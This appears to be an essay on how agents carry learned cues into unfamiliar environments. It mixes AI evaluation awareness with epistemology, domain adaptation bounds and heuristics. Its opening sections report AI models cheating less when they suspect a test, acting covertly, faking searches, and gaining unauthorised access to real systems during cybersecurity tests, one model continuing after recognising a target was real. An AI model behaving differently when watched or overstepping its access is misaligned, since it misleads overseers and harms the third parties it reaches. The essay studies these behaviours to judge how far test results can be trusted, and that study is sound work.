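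In a smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a task that tempts agents to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task. The added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures. If that hint caused the drop, the result would agree with Hsu and Arnesen's.

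Other findings on whether awareness of being tested changes behavior vary as much. Over the o3 training run, stated awareness rose tenfold, while the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended about where it began. However, the 2025 work found that reasoning about being in a test did affect how often the finished o3 misbehaved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had little effect on reasoning models. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This shows that a model's behavior can depend on whether it is being tested and that this dependence can sometimes be removed, but the researchers had created the dependence through training.

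### When the targets were real

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access. But the internet was accessible because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the test environment's supplier.

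The models were therefore right that they were in a test, but for most of each run they were wrong about what it contained. According to Anthropic, they believed the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. The false instruction made this mistake easier to make. Such tests also often include realistic details, so a realistic target is poor evidence that a system is real.

The three models responded differently to later evidence. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its secure connections and because the systems gave the year as 2026. Both the authorities and the date were genuine. Anthropic does not explain why the date looked wrong, but a model trained mainly on older text might take any current date as a sign of a simulation.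 If so, the date would mislead it on every real system. Mythos 5 never reconsidered, and assumed the real systems' reactions were scripted.

An internal research model also assumed at first that everything was simulated. It later noticed that a system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to interpret. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the target was real and continued. The account describes the model reasoning in only two of them that the real company must be part of the exercise, although elsewhere it gives this as the reason whenever a model recognised a real system and continued. How Opus 4.7 understood its situation in the other two runs is unclear, so they cannot show whether it misunderstood the limits on what it was allowed to do or disregarded them.

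This account relies on the models' written reasoning as reported by Anthropic, which was arranging for METR, an independent evaluator, to review the transcripts. Only the newest model stopped, but Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The incidents also cannot show how often an agent would make this mistake without a false instruction. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, advise it to act as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test. An agent that ignored this advice whenever it was 95% sure it was in a simulation would, if its confidence were accurate, be acting on real systems one time in 20.

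### What a good test result supports

Developers want test results to predict behaviour in use. The argument has four steps:

1. In the test, the agent behaved well in a certain share of cases.
2. The test covered the situations that arise in use.
3. The agent's behaviour does not depend on cues that differ between the test and use.
4. The agent will therefore behave well about as often in use.

A simple formula shows what happens if step 3 is false. Let a be the share of cases that the agent takes for a test, mₜ its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and mᵣ its rate in the cases it takes for real:

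overall rate of misbehaviour = a × mₜ + (1 − a) × mᵣ

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of the cases it believes are tests (mₜ) and 10% of the cases it believes are real (mᵣ). If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2.8%. If it mistakes 5% of real work for a test, its rate in real use is about 9.6%. If mₜ and mᵣ were reversed, the measured rate would be 8.2% and the rate in real use about 1.5%. If mₜ and mᵣ are equal, the agent's beliefs about whether it is being tested do not affect its rate of misbehaviour, and step 3 holds.

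A test can plausibly make a model look better or worse than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it detects that its actions have no consequences. Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in the test, whereas Fable 5.2 cheated less when told about the benchmark. Developers therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that every test makes the model look better.

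The formula also helps to interpret an attempt to train models not to scheme. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of o3's test cases. But the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that some of the project's alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. Even if awareness had risen from 40% to 80% and the model never acted covertly while aware, covert actions would have fallen only threefold. Awareness could explain the whole reduction only if o3 recognised at least 97% of the tests after training, often without saying so. Training probably changed its behaviour as well, but 0.4% is not a safe estimate of the rate in real use.

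Test results can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI found that models with better scores on the test about warnings also tended to do better in real use, even though the scores were too low. Some evaluators have been more cautious about absolute judgements. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside organisation declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

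Step 2 can fail even if the agent behaves consistently. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave some staff a model built for very long tasks, then paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. Tests can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it.

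### Making tests resemble real use

The fog experiments gave misleading results when their scenes combined cues in ways that drivers never see. Williams and colleagues avoid much of this problem by starting from real conversations. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated cases as tests, close to the 5.38% it classified as tests in real use.

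The researchers used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 and earlier models would misbehave after release. Among the types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. Prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted it correctly in 7. For GPT-5.4's actual rates, however, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

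The worst forecasting error was for how often a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not to changes in what users asked.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased agent use the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses and gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judging model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one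 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

That result applies to one judge, GPT-5.4. OpenAI warns that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that a task is a test even when it was taken from real use.

Making a test more realistic does not always change its result. A project on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gave extra resources to Petri, an automated auditor that normally has to invent its own instructions, tools and code. This raised the share of comparisons in which Petri's scenarios were judged more realistic than real sessions from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often the models cheated. The models may not have been responding to the signs of testing that the researchers removed. They may also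 have continued to recognise the scenarios as tests, since these were still usually judged less realistic than real sessions.

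## What can be inferred about an unfamiliar environment

Mayflies on asphalt and beetles on bottles responded to an imitation as if it were the real thing. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) considers someone who sees the real thing among imitations. Henry is driving through the countryside, naming what he sees for his son. He gets a good look at a barn and correctly calls it a barn. He doesn't know that he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. If a façade had stood there instead, he would have called it a barn too.

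Goldman expects most people to say that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, and to take this back once they hear about the façades. Henry's belief is true and his evidence is the same in both cases, so a theory that equates knowledge with justified true belief cannot explain the change. Goldman proposes that people know something only if they can tell the actual situation apart from every relevant alternative in which their belief would be false. Henry could be looking at a façade in any district, but the façades nearby make that possibility relevant.

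The front of the building is Henry's cue, and the barn is its cause. Suppose the district has one real barn and 19 façades, so the cue validity of a barn-like front there is 5%. If the surrounding county has another 980 real barns and no more façades, the cue validity for the whole county is 98%. Both figures are correct, and Henry cannot work out which to use from what he sees from the road. Goldman raises the same difficulty when he asks whether façades would matter if they stood only in Sweden. He leaves open whether the question has a correct answer, though he is attracted to the view that the meaning of "know" does not determine one.

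People may not share the intuition that Henry lacks knowledge. In a 2014 study, David Colaço, Wesley Buckwalter, Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery gave members of the public fake-barn stories. Participants were less willing to attribute knowledge than in ordinary cases, but they generally still did. Younger people attributed it more than older people. A theory of knowledge that relies on this example therefore has a weak foundation. Whether or not people think Henry has knowledge, he would misidentify 19 of the 20 barn-like buildings in the district.

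### Which environment sets the standard

Whether Henry's belief is justified is a separate question. According to process reliabilism, which Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true (*Reliabilist Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Perception and memory usually qualify, but wishful thinking does not. Reliability here is a success rate, so it is closer to cue validity than to cue precision. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) still counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification, despite well-known problems.

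One of these is the generality problem. The process behind Henry's belief can be described as seeing, as recognising buildings in good light, or as judging barns by their fronts, and each description covers a different set of cases with a different success rate. Even with the description settled, the success rate depends on where one counts the cases, so Henry's belief is justified if one counts across the county but not if one counts only within the district.

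The new evil demon problem takes this dependence on the environment to its extreme. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* traces it to work by Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer in 1983 and 1984. Imagine a person who has exactly your experiences and memories and reasons exactly as you do, but whom a demon deceives about everything outside their mind. The argument runs:

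1. This person's beliefs are as justified as yours.
2. The processes that produce them are unreliable.
3. A belief can therefore be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

The picker with healthy eyes in the shed is a milder case. The picker reasons as carefully there as in the orchard, so it would be harsh to call the judgements irrational just because the shed's lamps are misleading.

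Some reliabilists reject the premise that the deceived person's beliefs are justified. They compare this person to someone who has an excuse for breaking a rule but has still broken it. Others accept the premise but measure reliability in a different environment. In 1986 Goldman suggested using "normal worlds", in which our general beliefs about the actual world are true. Perception is reliable there, so the deceived person's beliefs are justified. But clairvoyance is unreliable in normal worlds, so it could never justify a belief, even in a world where it worked perfectly. Critics also object that the proposal makes it trivial that our general beliefs are justified, since those beliefs define what is normal.

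On Jarrett Leplin's account, a reliable method never produces a false belief in normal conditions, which are the conditions typical of the occasions when the method is usable. A thermometer can therefore be reliable even if it fails in extreme heat. David Christensen has asked whether this standard is too strict. Face recognition, for example, does not meet it, because people sometimes misidentify faces in normal conditions.

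Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer measure reliability in a person's "home world", the set of environments that give the person's thoughts their content. Their view comes closest to judging an agent by its home environment. In a kind of case that Juan Comesaña had already raised in 2002, a demon leaves someone alone for thirty years and then starts to deceive them. The person seems as justified the day after the change as the day before. Home-world reliabilism can accommodate this judgment, but it then implies that nothing relevant to justification happened on the day the person's perceptions became false, which some reliabilists would find hard to accept.

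Ernest Sosa and Comesaña allow two standards, one based on how a process performs in the believer's environment and the other on how it performs in ours. Goldman objected that ordinary people do not distinguish these when they call a belief justified. He may be right, but the distinction is still useful. The picker's rule is right 90% of the time at home, which is a reason to trust the way the picker learned it. In the shed it is right 48% of the time, which is a reason to stop using it there. Settling what "justified" means would not help an agent that knows only the home figure to work out the shed figure.

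### Why home data cannot choose between two rules

Suppose that in the home orchard every ripe fruit is both red and soft, and every unripe fruit is green and hard. A picker could learn to pick red fruit or to pick soft fruit. In another orchard, some fruit is red and hard and some is green and soft. The argument that the picker's experience cannot settle which rule to use there has four steps:

1. Colour and softness always coincide at home.
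2. The home data therefore fit the colour rule and the softness rule equally well.
3. The two rules give different answers in some other environment.
4. The home data alone therefore cannot show which rule is right there.

In practice, cues that usually occur together rarely do so every time. If one fruit in 1,000 is red and hard, a picker who examines 100 fruits has a 90% chance of seeing no red, hard fruit, while one who examines 3,000 has only a 5% chance. More data from the familiar environment can help if such exceptions exist, but the picker must also notice these fruits and find out whether they are ripe.

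A picker who works in several orchards is more likely to see colour and softness occur separately. According to *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), varied training data cover a new environment if its distribution is a mixture of the training distributions. For example, a picker who knows one orchard where 20% of the fruit is red and another where 60% is red can mix the two to match any orchard between those shares, but no mixture of them contains purple fruit. Even a hundred orchards with different soils and weather don't help a picker choose between colour and softness if the two cues coincide in all of them.

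Intervention can separate cues that otherwise always occur together. A fruit picker, for example, could tie paper bags over some of the fruit early in the season, so that it ripens in the dark and stays green. If the bagged fruit turns soft and tastes ripe, softness is a better guide to ripeness than colour when there is little light. Kriska and colleagues similarly laid out sheets that were dark but polarised light only weakly. The experimenter still has to choose which cues to separate, and will miss any that nobody has thought of.

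Because the two rules predicted the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, and those odds need not be even. A picker who starts out considering the softness rule three times as probable as the other will still do so after 10,000 fruits. The preference comes entirely from the prior, which raises the question of where a good prior would come from.

When several rules fit the same data, the usual suggestion is to prefer the simplest. Bickel (2020) argues in *An Explanatory Rationale for Priors Sharpened Into Occam's Razors* that simpler patterns of data deserve extra prior probability to the extent that complicated ones require more coincidences to produce them. This counts against a rule such as "red fruit is ripe until next Tuesday and green fruit after that", which fits the home data as well as "red fruit is ripe" does. It does not help in choosing between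 colour and softness as signs of ripeness, since both rules are about equally simple. Preferring simplicity can also favour the wrong rule, as in CoinRun, where running to the right is arguably a simpler policy than finding the coin.

Causal knowledge is more useful in this example. Fruit softens because ripening breaks down its cell walls. In many apples, red skin depends on sunlight as well as ripeness, so it is more likely to mislead in a shadier orchard. The picker therefore has a good reason to prefer softness, but it comes from experiments on other fruit and not from the home orchard. This is consistent with the conclusion, which is about what the home data show by themselves. Evidence from other orchards and from interventions is also consistent with it, because both add information to ordinary experience at home.

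One can always imagine an environment that separates two cues, so the premise that the rules disagree somewhere is easy to satisfy. Whether the disagreement matters depends on whether the agent is likely to enter such an environment, which is also Goldman's question about Sweden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a relevant alternative as one that is realistic, fairly likely or true in a nearby possible world. A picker who will never leave the home orchard can ignore the difference between the rules as long as the orchard does not change.

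The argument is sound but narrow. It does not imply that all guesses about a new environment are equally good, and an agent that has learned both rules can still notice a change. The two rules give conflicting predictions for the first hard red fruit, so the picker learns that something has changed before tasting it. Tasting the fruit then shows which rule was right about it.

### Correcting for cues that have become more common

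Mathematical guarantees replace causal knowledge with explicit assumptions. The strongest guarantee applies to covariate shift, in which cues become more or less common but keep their meaning. An agent can then estimate its error in the new environment by giving each home example a weight:

weight = how often the cue occurs in the new environment ÷ how often it occurs at home

This is called importance weighting. At home, 42% of the fruit is red, and on the trader's stall 80% is. Each red fruit from home therefore gets a weight of 80/42, or about 1.9, and each green fruit gets a weight of 20/58, or about 0.34. The colour rule is wrong about 14.3% of red fruit and 6.9% of green fruit. The weighted error is

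0.42 × 1.9 × 0.143 + 0.58 × 0.34 × 0.069 ≈ 0.13

This matches the rule's true error on the stall, and the picker can calculate it without cutting open any of the trader's fruit. A learner can also use the weights during training to make fewer mistakes on cues that will be common later. This helps most when the learner is limited to simple rules that can't get every case right.

Importance weighting fails if the new environment contains a cue that never occurs at home, because calculating the cue's weight would require dividing by zero. Cues that are merely rare at home also cause trouble. Suppose purple fruit makes up 0.1% of the home orchard and 30% of the new one. A sample of 1,000 fruits from home would contain about one purple fruit, which would have a weight of 300 and determine 30% of the estimate. By a standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, the 1,000 fruits would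 give an estimate only about as precise as one from 11 fruits sampled in the new orchard. Corinna Cortes, Yishay Mansour and Mehryar Mohri worked out guarantees for importance weighting in 2010, according to Mohri's lecture slides.

Importance weighting also gives a wrong answer if the meaning of the cues has changed. In the shed, it would again predict an error of about 13% when the true error is 52%, because it uses only the colours of the new fruit.

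### A bound on the error elsewhere

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do not assume that cues keep their meaning. They consider a learner that chooses from a fixed set of rules, such as all the rules that use only colour, and prove that for every rule in the set

new error ≤ home error + divergence term + λ

Two rules in the set may disagree on a different share of cases at home than in the new environment. The divergence term is the largest difference between these two shares for any pair of rules. The best shared rule is the single rule with the lowest total error across the two environments, and the last term, λ, is that total. When the learner estimates the divergence from samples, the bound includes a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.

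The proof takes three steps:

1. In the new environment, the learned rule is wrong only where the best shared rule is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. The two rules disagree at most a little more often there than at home, and the divergence term limits how much more.
3. At home, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement is no larger than the sum of their home errors.

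Adding these up gives the bound, with the best shared rule's errors in the two environments forming λ.

Suppose the home error is 0.05, the divergence term is 0.10 and λ is 0.02. The error in the new environment is then at most 0.17. If λ is 0.60 instead, the bound rises to 0.75, which is worse than tossing a coin. λ is the lowest total error that any rule in the set can achieve across the two environments, so a rule with a home error of 0.05 must have an error of at least 0.55 in the new one. This holds even if the two environments look identical and the divergence is zero. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that reducing the divergence may not be enough when no rule does well in both environments, which limits methods that process data to make two environments look alike.

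The learner can measure the home error from home data. It can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell home examples from new ones, which requires examples from both places but no answers. To calculate λ, it would need correct answers from the new environment, because λ depends on how often a rule is wrong there. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a learner with enough of these answers to calculate λ accurately would not need to adapt a rule from elsewhere.

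The orchard example shows how much the bound depends on λ. The table applies the bound to the rule that red fruit is ripe, assuming the learner can choose any rule based on colour.

| New environment | Home error | Divergence term | λ | Bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early season | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Trader's stall | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Under the lamps | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 1.14 | 0.52 |

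The divergence terms for the stall and the shed are nearly the same, so most of the difference between their bounds comes from λ. The bound is also very loose. It allows an error of 0.71 on the stall, where the true error is 0.13, and in the shed it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) concludes from a related bound that a rule will generalise less well as the divergence and the joint error increase. The stall is a counterexample to the claim about divergence, because the rule does nearly as well there as at home. A larger divergence weakens the guarantee, but the rule may still work.

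Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory's main relationships on Amazon reviews, using a classifier that labeled them positive or negative. They trained it on reviews of one kind of product and tested it on reviews of clothing. The classifier did worse when its training reviews were easier to tell apart from clothing reviews. The researchers had too little data for the bound to yield meaningful numbers. They treated λ as negligible because a single good rule probably exists for all products. Most words used to praise a book, for example, are also used to praise a kitchen appliance. This assumption is sensible, but it comes from knowing how people write reviews.

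A learner with some answers from the new environment can combine them with its home data. The theory shows that, with settings chosen to resemble the review experiments, this stops helping once the learner has about 3,130 answers from the new environment. Beyond that, using the home data increases error, however much home data there is, because the differences between the environments add more error than the extra data remove.

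Other bounds do not use λ but still require knowing the correct answers. *On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes one that replaces λ with the error that the correct rule for one environment would make in the other. Calculating this error requires knowing the correct rules for both environments.

### Whether priors should match home frequencies

An agent that has to act before it gets any feedback from a new environment will rely on its prior. Many perception researchers assume that the ideal prior matches how often each cause occurs in the agent's environment. Feldman (2013) disagrees in *Tuning Your Priors to the World*. In traditional Bayesian philosophy, a probability is a degree of belief and not a frequency in the world, so there is no "true" prior to match. *What Are the "True" Statistics of the Environment?* develops this point. Feldman also argues that an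 agent that copies the frequencies it has observed will fit its prior to accidents of its experience, and will then do worse in later encounters with the same environment.

The second reason matters more for an agent's accuracy. Suppose a picker has tasted 10 fruits in an orchard and all were ripe. A prior that copies this record gives unripe fruit a probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule no cue could raise that probability, since any number multiplied by zero is zero. Feldman recommends priors that are simpler and more entropic, which means they spread probability more evenly over the possibilities. One old method adds one imaginary ripe fruit and one imaginary unripe one to the record, which gives unripe fruit a probability of 1/12.

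If every share of ripe fruit is equally likely beforehand, this method has an average squared error of 1/72 after 10 fruits, about 17% lower than the 1/60 from copying the record. After 1,000 fruits the error is only 0.2% lower, so overfitting is a weak reason for an agent with long experience to depart from the frequencies it observed at home.

People who allow for the possibility that a new environment differs from the old one can revise their expectations after a few observations. Suppose a fruit picker arrives at a new orchard believing there is an 80% chance that 40% of the fruit is ripe, as at home, and a 20% chance that the share is different, with every value from none to all equally likely. The picker's first estimate is that 42% of the fruit is ripe. If the first 10 fruits the picker tastes are all unripe, the probability that the orchard differs from home rises from 20% to 79%,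 and the estimate of ripe fruit falls to 15%. A picker who was certain that the orchard matched home would still expect 40%.

In a familiar orchard, this flexibility will sometimes lead a picker to mistake an unlucky run of fruit for a change in the orchard. It is worthwhile only if changes are reasonably common or mistakes after a change are serious. It also helps only an agent that gets feedback on its guesses. A pilot in cloud lacks that feedback, and would still feel a false climb, though a smaller one, even if the pilot's sense of balance allowed for a wider range of accelerations.

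### When simple rules travel well

An agent can also limit how closely its rule fits the home environment by using a simpler rule. In 1996, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described one such rule, called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, a person starts with the cue that has most often been right, such as whether a city is the national capital. If only one of the cities is a capital, the person chooses it and ignores the other cues. If the cue does not distinguish them, the person tries the next best cue, and guesses if the cues run out.

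Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression in 1999, using 20 sets of real data. On the cases used to fit the rules, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On the remaining cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. Regression estimates a weight for every cue, and with few examples some of these weights reflect chance. Take-the-best learns only the order of the cues and the direction each one points, which leaves less room for such errors.

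These remaining cases came from the same environments, so the study shows that a simple rule can generalise better from a small sample, but not that the rule still works when the environment changes. That depends on what changes. Suppose the best weights for three yes-or-no cues are 4, 2 and 1. The first cue outweighs the other two together, and the second outweighs the third, so adding up the weighted cues always gives the same choice as take-the-best. This remains true if the best weights in a new environment are 10, 3 and 2, so take-the-best needs no adjustment. If they are 3, 2 and 2, the second and third cues together should outweigh the first, but take-the-best will still follow the first.

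Take-the-best is most vulnerable when its leading cue fails. Suppose that three cues always give an answer and are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other. Take-the-best uses only the leading cue, so it is right 80% of the time, while a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If the leading cue becomes worthless in a new environment and is right only half the time, take-the-best falls to 50% and the vote to 80%. The vote is also simple, since it estimates no weights. It stays more accurate in the new environment because it uses several cues whose errors are independent, much as Brunswik's organisms substitute one cue for another. It would lose this advantage if the same change, such as new lighting, spoiled all three cues.

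A simple rule therefore protects an agent from chance patterns in a small sample and from changes in details that the rule ignores. But the classifier in Li's minimal model was nearly as simple as possible, and it still failed where its shortcut stopped working.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

An agent can draw the wrong conclusions from even unlimited experience if it sees an unrepresentative part of the world. In *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, Robin Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer (2015) distinguish the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they use it. They call a learning environment kind if the two settings match closely and wicked if they do not. They consider a close match necessary for accurate inference, and suggest that people can find out what needs correcting by looking for the mismatch.

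Whether a learning environment is kind therefore depends on where the learner will apply what they learned. The home orchard is a kind place to learn about fruit for someone who will stay there, but a wicked one for someone who will work in the shed. An agent cannot tell from its home experience alone whether that experience has been kind, for the same reason it cannot calculate λ.

A mismatch can arise even when people stay in the same environment, because their own actions affect the outcomes they observe. Hogarth describes an American physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers without washing his hands between patients, and so infected many of them himself. Each correct prediction strengthened his mistaken belief that he could foresee the disease.

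Selective feedback has a less dramatic effect. Suppose a picker picks only red fruit and finds that 86% of it is ripe. The farmer then plants a second variety that stays green when it ripens, so that half of the green fruit is now ripe. The picker's success rate stays at 86%, and picking more red fruit will never reveal the ripe green fruit left on the trees. Similarly, animals that avoid a good habitat don't get the experience that would show them it is good.

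The picker can get feedback on the rule by occasionally cutting open a green fruit that it rejects. If half of the green fruit in the new orchard is ripe, the chance of finding at most one ripe fruit among ten green ones is about 1%. In the old orchard, where 7% of green fruit was ripe, the chance was about 85%. Cutting open ten green fruit, which the picker expects to waste, would therefore usually be enough to reveal the change.
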